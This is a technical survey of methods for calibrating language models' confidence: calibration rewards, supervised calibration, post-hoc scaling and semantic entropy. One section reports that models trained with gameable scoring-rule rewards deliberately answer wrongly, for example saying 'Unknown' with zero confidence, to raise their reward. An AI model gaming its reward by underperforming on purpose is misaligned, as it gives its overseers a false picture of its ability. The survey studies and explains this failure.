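Training can bring a model's stated confidence close to its accuracy, at least on questions like the ones it trained on. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) first demonstrated this in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, by fine-tuning GPT-3 to answer elementary math problems and state how likely each answer was to be right. The training target for its stated confidence was its measured accuracy. GPT-3 couldn't succeed by imitating how people express doubt, because its strengths in math are very different from people's. Its stated confidence became reasonably well calibrated, even on types of problems it hadn't trained on, and didn't simply repeat the information in its token probabilities.

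A target like this is only an estimate, because we can observe whether an answer was right but not its probability of being right. Reinforcement learning can use just the observed correctness if the reward includes a proper scoring rule, because the model then gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability.

### Proper scoring rules as rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers and states a confidence q. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

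R = y − (q − y)².

The first term is the usual RLVR reward, which on its own gives the model no reason to be calibrated. The second is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

If a model honestly states a confidence q equal to its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p². At p = 0.7, that is 0.49, compared with 0.40 for claiming certainty. The expected reward is also highest for the answer most likely to be correct. If Canberra has a 0.6 chance of being right and Sydney 0.4, a model that states its confidence honestly has an expected reward of 0.36 for answering Canberra and 0.16 for answering Sydney.

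The Brier term alone would not be enough, because a model could get a perfect score by answering every question with nonsense and a confidence of 0. With honest confidence, an answer that has probability p of being correct would earn −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.21 at p = 0.7 but 0 for an answer that is sure to be wrong.

Adding a reward for correctness doesn't fix this problem for every proper scoring rule. With log loss in place of the Brier score, honest confidence earns

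p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

An answer that is sure to be wrong scores 0, while one with p = 0.3 scores about −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer therefore scores higher than an honest attempt whenever p is below about 0.65.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards a model can game in this way. A model can game a reward based on a proper scoring rule if a right answer ever gets a lower reward than a wrong one with the same stated confidence, q. With RLCR, the right answer's reward is always higher by 2q. With log loss, the difference is 1 + ln(q/(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below 0.27, so in that range the model would increase its reward by becoming less accurate.

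An experiment tested this on Qwen2.5 3B using HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Two paragraphs were removed at random, so some questions lacked the necessary information. The table shows accuracy after training with different rewards.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
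| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the Brier term is doubled, a model earns more reward by giving up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. Accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones after this change, as expected if the model was choosing which questions to fail. Some models trained with gameable rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Log loss did no visible harm when Tan and colleagues gave it a weight of about 0.19, because at that weight the model has an incentive to fail only when its confidence is below 0.5%.

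A model doesn't necessarily exploit a flawed reward, however. On BigMath, a set of math problems, doubling the Brier term had almost no effect on accuracy. Training can also go badly with a sound reward. Tan and colleagues prove that a hybrid of the Brier score and log loss can't be exploited, but training with it lowered accuracy on the easier problems of another math set from 53% to 33%.

### What RLCR achieved

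Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each came with eight paragraphs, of which two, one or none were relevant, so the model had reason to be uncertain. They compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR and with three separate models that predicted whether the RLVR model's answers were correct. Two were classifiers built from a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained with log loss and the other with the Brier score. The third was a linear probe on the RLVR model's activations. The "other datasets" in the table are six sets of trivia, science, math and commonsense questions not used in training.

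| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with log-loss classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR with Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| RLVR with probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
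| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR model must have stated almost total confidence in every answer, since its ECE equals its error rate and its AUROC is at chance. RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. On the other datasets, RLCR beat the log-loss classifier slightly on ECE and by more on AUROC. It also needed only one model instead of two.

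RLCR's advantage over the classifiers did not hold in math. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR had the same ECE as both classifiers (0.10) but a lower AUROC (0.67, compared with 0.78 for both classifiers).

The RLCR prompt also told the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number, which might explain some of the improvement in calibration. Damani and colleagues tested the instruction and the reward separately, and the reward accounted for most of the improvement. Giving the RLVR model the same instruction lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still reached 0.09 without the analysis, using fewer than half as many tokens.

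An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers per question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. The total, which should be at most 1, was usually close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that training should separate the goals of accuracy and calibration because they conflict when a model is overconfident. Their proof assumes that correct responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Under this assumption, making correct responses more likely also raises average confidence, which was already too high.

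But the proof holds accuracy fixed in deriving the effect on calibration. Suppose training moves 10 percentage points of probability from wrong responses with a confidence of 0.8 to right ones with a confidence of 0.9. Average confidence rises by 0.01 and accuracy by 0.10, so the model becomes less overconfident. Because confidences lie between 0 and 1, such a move can't raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy. The proof therefore doesn't establish a fundamental conflict between the two goals, though they could still interfere in practice, for example if the calibration term makes the reward noisier.

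The method that Ma and colleagues propose, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), uses the correctness reward to update only the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward to update only the stated confidence. The confidence reward is

−|q − (λa + (1 − λ)y)|,

where a is the share of correct answers among all the responses sampled for that question, y is 1 if this response is correct and 0 if not, and λ sets the balance between them. The share a is a less noisy signal than the result of one attempt.

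This reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the model gets a question right 70% of the time. The target is 0.85 for a right response and 0.35 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell whether its response is right, its best choice is to state 0.85, because the expected absolute difference is smallest at the more common target, not at the average target of 0.7.

Ma and colleagues report that RLCR lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 32.8%, while DCPO reached 41.6%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to about two. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) later compared the same methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B, and found no loss of accuracy from RLCR.

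| Accuracy | Ordinary RL | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | – |
| Damani and colleagues, three math sets | 72.9% | 72.7% | – |
| Ma and colleagues, five math sets | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, three programming sets | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, eight math sets | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |

The 57.4% is for a model that also had to state its confidence. The same model scored 60.4% without that request, so asking for a number lowered accuracy more than RLCR's reward did. The programming results are the best evidence of a real loss of accuracy, but they come from one study. Wang and colleagues also found that neither DCPO nor RLCR was clearly better calibrated. DCPO had the lower ECE on math (0.122 compared with 0.145), while RLCR had the higher AUROC and was slightly better calibrated on general questions.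 Calibration training probably reduces accuracy only a little when the model can't game the reward, and the size of the reduction seems to depend on implementation details.

### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the question of whether calibration training lowers accuracy by training only the model's confidence ratings. The model answers a question, then rates its confidence from 0 to 10. If q is that rating expressed as a probability, the reward is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, with limits that keep it finite when the model states 0 or 10. This log-loss reward is safe here because the model can't increase it by changing the answer.

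They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA with PPO. Its accuracy stayed at 63%, and its stated confidence improved greatly:

| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Stated confidence after PPO-C | 0.361 | 0.544 |
| Sampled agreement | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Stated confidence after Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 |

PPO-C, the RLHF remedy from the last section, did not help in this test, perhaps because it rewards confidence in responses that people would like rather than in correct ones. The probe was about as well calibrated as Rewarding Doubt, and it had the lower ECE on four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5 3B, for example, the probe's ECE was 0.019, while Rewarding Doubt lowered the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.533 to 0.148. A developer with access to the activations may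 therefore get better calibration on familiar questions from a probe, which is much simpler to train.

Rewarding Doubt transferred better to new subjects. On medical exam questions, the model trained on trivia had an ECE of 0.115, compared with 0.210 for the probe and 0.448 before training. Its AUROC on those questions was 0.66, compared with 0.86 on trivia. On commonsense questions, its ECE was 0.293, no better than before training, although its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

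### Supervised training and the need for low confidence

Reinforcement learning can improve only the outputs that a model actually produces. Wang and colleagues found that three recent models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to math problems, including the wrong ones. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right but states 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.5 in the other 1%. For a simple model of this choice, the push toward 0.5 is

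π(u − ū),

where π is the probability of stating 0.5, u its expected reward and ū the average reward. With the Brier score, the push is about 0.002. If the model stated 0.5 half the time, the push would be about 0.05, or 25 times as strong.

This would explain why RLCR can lower a model's average confidence while the model still fails to distinguish hard questions from easy ones. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

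Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 35 of the 50 are right, the right responses get a target of 0.85 and the wrong ones 0.35, so the average target across all 50 equals the success rate of 0.7. The training set has equal numbers of responses for each target value, so the model trains on the whole range. It learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't copy mistakes.

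| Training of Qwen3-8B | Math: ECE | AUROC | General questions: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone matched RLCR's calibration on math, but on general questions it made confidence less informative than before training. Combining CalibSFT with RLCR worked best. CalibSFT also lowered ECE and raised AUROC for the other four reinforcement learning methods tested, including DCPO and Rewarding Doubt, and average accuracy rose slightly.

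Damani and colleagues tried a similar idea. Before applying RLCR to math, they trained the model on 500 solutions with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. This improved calibration, but accuracy on other datasets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. CalibSFT, which uses the model's own responses throughout, caused no such drop.

Cacioli discovered by accident that training needs low-confidence examples. The experiment was meant to teach Gemma 3 4B to state, in one response, the confidence implied by ten sampled answers. Cacioli published the plan before collecting the results, which makes a failure harder to hide. The target confidence for each question rose with the number of correct samples, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training on wrong answers, the plan was to keep only questions where the most common answer was right, which excluded every question with a 5% target.

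The training failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the plan said to stop. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low targets, and a model that learned to say 95% every time would have fitted the remaining data well. (Fine-tuning on facts that a model already knew caused overconfidence in a similar way.)

Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter in an unplanned follow-up. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with randomly shuffled targets stayed at chance. But the model now almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and its answers at those levels were right 22% and 77% of the time. It had learned to sort its answers into two groups. Its ECE was roughly 0.18, and its accuracy was still 7.5 percentage points lower than before training.

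The paper describes the targets as self-consistency, but they count correct samples rather than matching ones, which requires an answer key. This explains why the ten-sample signal had an AUROC of 0.999. Agreement among samples can't be that good a signal, because a model may give the same wrong answer ten times. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training on measured accuracy than about distilling agreement.

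### Metacognitive feedback

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) mainly trains a model to state confidence that matches the agreement among its sampled answers, whether or not they are right. The earlier study of hedging words had the same aim, but here the model states a number for each sentence. The reward also includes smaller terms for accuracy and ordinary calibration.

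The "metacognitive" part asks the model to judge how well it did. Let F be the share of sentences in a response whose stated confidence is close to the sampled agreement, and F̂ the model's own prediction of that share. The method computes

Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)²

and, for responses that match sampled agreement better than average, multiplies that part of the advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose half the sentences match and the model predicts 80%. Then Z is 0.91, and the multiplier is 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. A fairly poor prediction therefore loses little, and some of the method's benefit may come simply from giving matching responses almost twice the weight.

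Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 factual questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets. Their main score measures how closely stated confidence matches sampled agreement, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Model and training | Match with agreement | Accuracy | Brier score of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
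| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

"Ordinary" means the same rewards without the multiplier. Even with prompts designed to improve the match, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.70 and GPT-5 0.61. The last column compares sampled agreement, not stated confidence, with whether the answers were right. On this measure, metacognitive feedback did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning for Llama and better for Qwen. So the method reliably taught both models to report their own consistency, but its effect on calibration was mixed.

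### Grading that pays for "I don't know"

Developers also choose models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave only partial credit. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. A model that never guesses when unsure will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical one that always does.

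Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.2 on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9.

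Some school exams have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, to adopt them, since developers can ignore a separate test of false statements. They also want the instructions to state the target. Otherwise, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others. A single model can adapt to any target it is given, which they call behavioral calibration. An evaluator can check this by comparing right and wrong answers across targets, without asking the model for a percentage.

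This grading is closely related to RLCR. Suppose a model states a confidence q, and a grader then draws a target t at random and counts the answer only if q is above t. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the scores over the targets gives a reward that a model can't game. If the probability density of the targets is 2(1 − t), which makes low targets more common, a right answer earns

∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

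and a wrong one earns

−∫₀^q 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −q².

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. RLCR therefore trains a model for a test with many different penalties, in which the model's stated confidence determines which questions it answers.

By 2026, researchers had begun to use the proposal for training. Tan and colleagues cite two projects from that year that built rewards from its penalties. But these rewards change only how a model learns, and a model that guesses will still score higher on a benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know."

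## Can confidence be corrected after training?

Developers can often repair much of a model's miscalibration without retraining it, by applying a simple formula to its confidence. The most common formula, temperature scaling, has only one adjustable number.

### Temperature scaling

A model first computes a score for each option, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by a number T before this conversion:

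q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

With two options, the confidence in the higher one is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/T)), where gap is the difference between their logits and T is the temperature. A gap of 2.2 gives a confidence of 0.90 at T = 1 and 0.75 at T = 2. The chosen answer stays the same at any temperature.

The method also works without the logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they sum to 1 has the same effect. At T = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have square roots of 0.949 and 0.316, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25.

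To choose T, a developer runs the model on held-out questions with known answers and picks the value that gives the lowest log loss. If 100 answers all had a gap of 2.2 and 75 were right, the best T would be 2. The search is easy because the loss is convex in 1/T. But if the model gets every held-out question right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, which would make the model completely certain of every answer. Mattei and Loureiro warn that this can happen when the held-out set is too small, and suggest keeping T at 1 or above.

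With two options, a larger gap between the logits means higher confidence at every temperature, so the ranking of answers by confidence can't change and AUROC stays the same. With more options, the ranking can change. For example, a model might give its chosen answer 0.60 on one question and split the rest evenly among three others. On a second question, it might give 0.55 to its chosen answer and 0.45 to one other. At T = 2, the first confidence falls to 0.41 and the second only to 0.53, which reverses their order.

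The statistician David Cox used this formula in 1958 to test the calibration of yes-or-no forecasts. Guo and colleagues popularized it for neural networks after it cut the ECE of their overconfident 110-layer image classifier from 0.165 to 0.013.

### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to the log-odds of a confidence c:

corrected log-odds = a × ln(c / (1 − c)) + b.

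The number a has the same effect as 1/T, and b raises or lowers every confidence. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) found a = 0.25 and b = −0.45 for one group of a model's decisions, which lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.57.

Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. Isotonic regression also assigns one value to each range of confidences, but the corrected value never falls as the original confidence rises. Suppose three equally large groups have confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and accuracies of 60%, 70% and 65%. Histogram binning uses these accuracies directly, so the most confident group gets a lower corrected confidence than the middle one. Isotonic regression merges the top two groups and gives both 67.5%.

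| Method | Numbers to fit | Assumption | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | The same change in sharpness suits every question | Least |
| Platt scaling | 2 | Corrected log-odds are a straight-line function of the original ones | Little |
| Histogram binning | One per bin | Answers in the same bin are about equally likely to be right | Enough for every bin |
| Isotonic regression | One per step | Accuracy never falls as confidence rises | More than Platt scaling |

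If a bin has 100 answers and 75 are right, its accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Ten such bins need 1,000 labeled answers to reach even that precision, whereas Platt scaling uses all 1,000 to estimate two numbers. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) notes that Platt scaling therefore does better than isotonic regression on small samples. Kumar and colleagues combine the two approaches by fitting a smooth curve, then averaging its values within bins. With 1,000 images, this gave a lower error than histogram binning, and the bins make the remaining error possible to estimate.

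In Guo and colleagues' tests on images and documents, temperature scaling gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than both histogram binning and isotonic regression in 13 of 19 cases. The held-out sets ranged from about 900 to 25,000 items. Matrix scaling, a much more flexible method, overfitted and raised a 110-layer classifier's ECE from 0.165 to 0.255.

### One temperature for a model trained with RLHF

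Kadavath and colleagues tried temperature scaling on a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model appeared very poorly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three evaluations. They cautioned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct.

In the earlier formula for RLHF with a KL penalty, training multiplies π₀(y) by exp(r(y)/β). If the reward r(y) equals k × ln π₀(y) plus a constant, the trained probability is proportional to π₀(y) raised to the power 1 + k/β, and a single temperature, T = 1 + k/β, recovers the starting model exactly. But if the reward favors an answer to which the starting model gave low probability, no temperature can restore the original probabilities.

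Temperature scaling also works on more recent models. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used labeled answers to fit a temperature for tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 3 27B. ECE on MMLU fell from 0.108–0.238 to 0.015–0.052. These are open models from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how well a single temperature would work on the newest commercial models.

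### Correction without labeled answers

Labeled answers can be expensive, especially in fields such as medicine. A developer can instead use unlabeled questions to choose the temperature that brings a tuned model's probabilities closest to its base model's, since base models are often well calibrated.

Choosing a temperature T to match a tuned model's confidence to its base model's works poorly on questions where the two models choose different answers. Suppose the tuned model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B 0.1, while the base model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Raising T moves the 0.9 toward 0.5, which always brings it closer to 0.3, so the best match is at an infinite temperature. Enough questions like this make the fitted T too high for all the others. The base model's confidence also reflects its own accuracy, which is usually lower than the tuned model's. If the models disagree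 on 30% of questions, and on those the tuned model is right 50% of the time and the base model 30%, copying the base model's confidence makes the tuned model underconfident by 0.06 on average.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, therefore use only questions where the tuned model and a pre-trained reference model agree, a method they call disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA). When the two models choose the same answer, they are right or wrong together, so the reference model's confidence can estimate the tuned model's accuracy. The reference does not have to be the tuned model's own base. Using Gemma 3 12B as the reference reduced the ECE of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, from 0.212 to 0.070 on medical exam questions.

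DACA also worked on versions of Llama 3.1 8B from successive stages of training:

| Training | ECE before | ECE after DACA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 0.149 | 0.046 |
| The same, then DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 |
| The same, then RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 |

In this series, DPO did much more harm than RLVR, and one temperature repaired most of the damage at each stage.

The paper also claims to prove that the best temperature is infinite for any question where the base model gives the tuned model's answer less than an equal share of the probability. This is true for two options but not in general. With four options, suppose the tuned model's logits are 3, 2.9, 0 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 0.20, 0.78, 0.01 and 0.01. The models choose different answers, and the base model gives the tuned model's answer less than a quarter of the probability, but a finite temperature still gives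 the best match because both models strongly prefer the first two options to the others.

Discarding every disagreement also hurts calibration, because the temperature must suit the questions where the models disagree as well. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models typically disagreed with their base on 29% of medical questions and 47% of math questions. Adding back about half of these questions improved calibration, but adding back nearly all of them made it worse again. SupportCal instead gives each disagreement a weight. If the base model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the tuned model's answer and 0.4 to its own top answer, the ratio is 0.75. If the same ratio averages 0.6 in other base models, the question's weight is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.

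Across 12 models, average ECE on the medical questions was 0.319 without correction, 0.067 with DACA and 0.051 with SupportCal. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a base model at all. On math questions, averaging each model's predictions over different orders of the options did as well as DACA (0.075 versus 0.078), but on medical questions it only reduced ECE to 0.180.

Dual-Align, a 2026 method, also compares the two models layer by layer, converting each layer's activations into probabilities for the options. On questions where the models agreed, these probabilities were similar in most layers, but the tuned model's final confidence was higher. When the models disagreed, their probabilities diverged sharply at one intermediate layer. Dual-Align still fits a single temperature, but it gives more weight to matching the final probabilities when this divergence is small, and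 to matching how evenly support for the chosen answer is spread over the later layers when it is large.

| ECE on MMLU | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature from labeled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Dual-Align came close to the labeled temperature without using labels. Finding the layer of separation for each question may be unnecessary, since starting at a fixed layer three quarters of the way through the network gave about the same ECE for Llama. DACA looked better in its own paper, where it roughly matched labeled temperature scaling on four models. But in those tests the labeled method had only a small validation set for each MMLU subject.

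### Correcting stated confidence

Developers can correct the confidence a model states even when the company behind it doesn't reveal token probabilities. In *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) asked Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral to write a probability for every possible label of a text. They warn against treating these probabilities as logits, because applying softmax to them distorts them even at T = 1, which should leave them unchanged. With two labels, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would become 0.73 and 0.27, and with 60 labels, no probability could exceed 0.044. On film reviews, this mistake led to a fitted temperature of 0.31, which would normally indicate underconfidence, although the model was overconfident.

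The remedy is to take the logarithm of each stated probability before dividing by T. ECE then fell in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and sampling setting. For Mixtral's classification of emotions, it fell from 0.169 to 0.049. For Claude 3 Sonnet on the same task, ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.039, but log loss, a proper scoring rule for the full set of probabilities, worsened from 2.11 to 2.30.

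If the model states only one number, Platt scaling can use the log-odds of that number. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so a developer must first cap it, for example at 99%. Histogram binning avoids this problem by replacing each stated value with the model's accuracy on held-out questions where it stated that value. Tian and colleagues did the same for phrases such as "Almost certain".

### Predicting which answers are right

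A developer can also use graded answers to train a separate predictor of correctness that draws on more information than the model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training target. The largest model's predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.864.

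Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared ways to train a predictor that uses both the question and the model's answer to estimate whether the answer is correct. They used about 20,000 graded examples and six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. One predictor was a probe, a small neural network that reads the activations of an unchanged model. The others also adapted the model with LoRA. The probe beat prompting methods on multiple-choice questions, but good results required LoRA when the model had to write its own answers. About 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat methods without training.

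LoRA training could itself cause overconfidence. Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions, which lowered ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716. They also found that a capable model could learn to judge other models' answers. These predictors therefore probably learn, in part, how hard a question is or how plausible an answer looks, rather than something only the answering model could know.

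Simple probes remain competitive, as they were against the calibration rewards in the last section. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, with 600 training examples per subject, linear probes were better calibrated than small neural networks, which overfitted. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict correctness before the model wrote anything, and the probes outperformed the model's stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applied a probe to the activations of two reasoning models just before the final answer. The probe was much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence, but hardly better than a majority vote at choosing among ten sampled answers.

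### What a correction can't add

Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning use only the original confidence, so two answers that both start at 0.9 get the same corrected value, even if one is right and the other wrong. In the math test described earlier, GPT-4 stated 100% for every answer. A correction could have lowered each 100% to the model's accuracy, but that would only have produced the constant forecaster. Probes can do better because activations may contain information missing from the stated number.

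Correcting a model's confidence can appear to help users find mistakes when it only makes them accept fewer answers. The DACA paper reports that, at every confidence threshold from 0.55 to 0.95, corrected models were more accurate on the answers above the threshold. But lowering an overconfident model's confidence leaves fewer answers above each threshold. When questions have two answer options, a user could select exactly the same answers by raising the threshold on the original confidence.

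The right correction also depends on the questions. A temperature of 2 was right in the first example because 75% of the answers with a logit gap of 2.2 were correct. If only 55% of answers with that gap were correct on harder questions, the corrected confidence of 0.75 would be 0.20 too high. Trained predictors can fail in the same way, and Kadavath and colleagues' trivia predictor was often poorly calibrated on other tasks. Refitting requires labeled answers to the new questions, or a base model that is well calibrated on them.

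## What is calibration for open-ended and long answers?

Calibration compares confidence with how often an event happens, but a long answer has no single event for the confidence to refer to. Suppose a model writes that Canberra is Australia's capital, that Walter Burley Griffin and Marion Mahony Griffin designed it, and that it lies on the Murray River. Only the third claim is wrong. A confidence of 0.8 in this text could mean the chance that every claim is right, the expected share of claims that are right, or how much a reader should trust the text on some question. Short open-ended answers are easier, because the main difficulty is that the same answer can be worded in many ways.

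### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. The model first answers ten times at temperature 1. A second language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other in the context of the question. (Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers in a similar way when they found base models well calibrated.) The last step adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals to sum to 1, and computes their entropy:

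SE = −Σ_g p_g ln p_g

Here p_g is the probability of group g. If the token probabilities aren't available, p_g can be the share of answers in the group, which worked about as well.

Suppose seven of ten answers name Canberra, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all the answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of "Canberra" could also give 2.30.

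Semantic entropy is not a probability of being right, so ECE doesn't apply to it. It can also rank answers differently from sampled agreement. If five answers name Canberra and five name Sydney, the entropy is 0.69, lower than in the first example, although agreement has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5.

The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily between samples. They tested it on six models and five sets of questions, asking for answers in full sentences. Its average AUROC was 0.790, versus 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Some of its mistakes came from the grouping. For example, when a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put these in separate groups, which raised its uncertainty estimate.

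Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, since five identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero (*Semantic Energy*, 2025). *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors which vary between samples become much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors stay as common or become more common. Semantic entropy should therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models grow. The other kinds of detector in that study also did poorly on repeated errors. Adding evidence from a second model's activations helped, because different models often repeat different mistakes.

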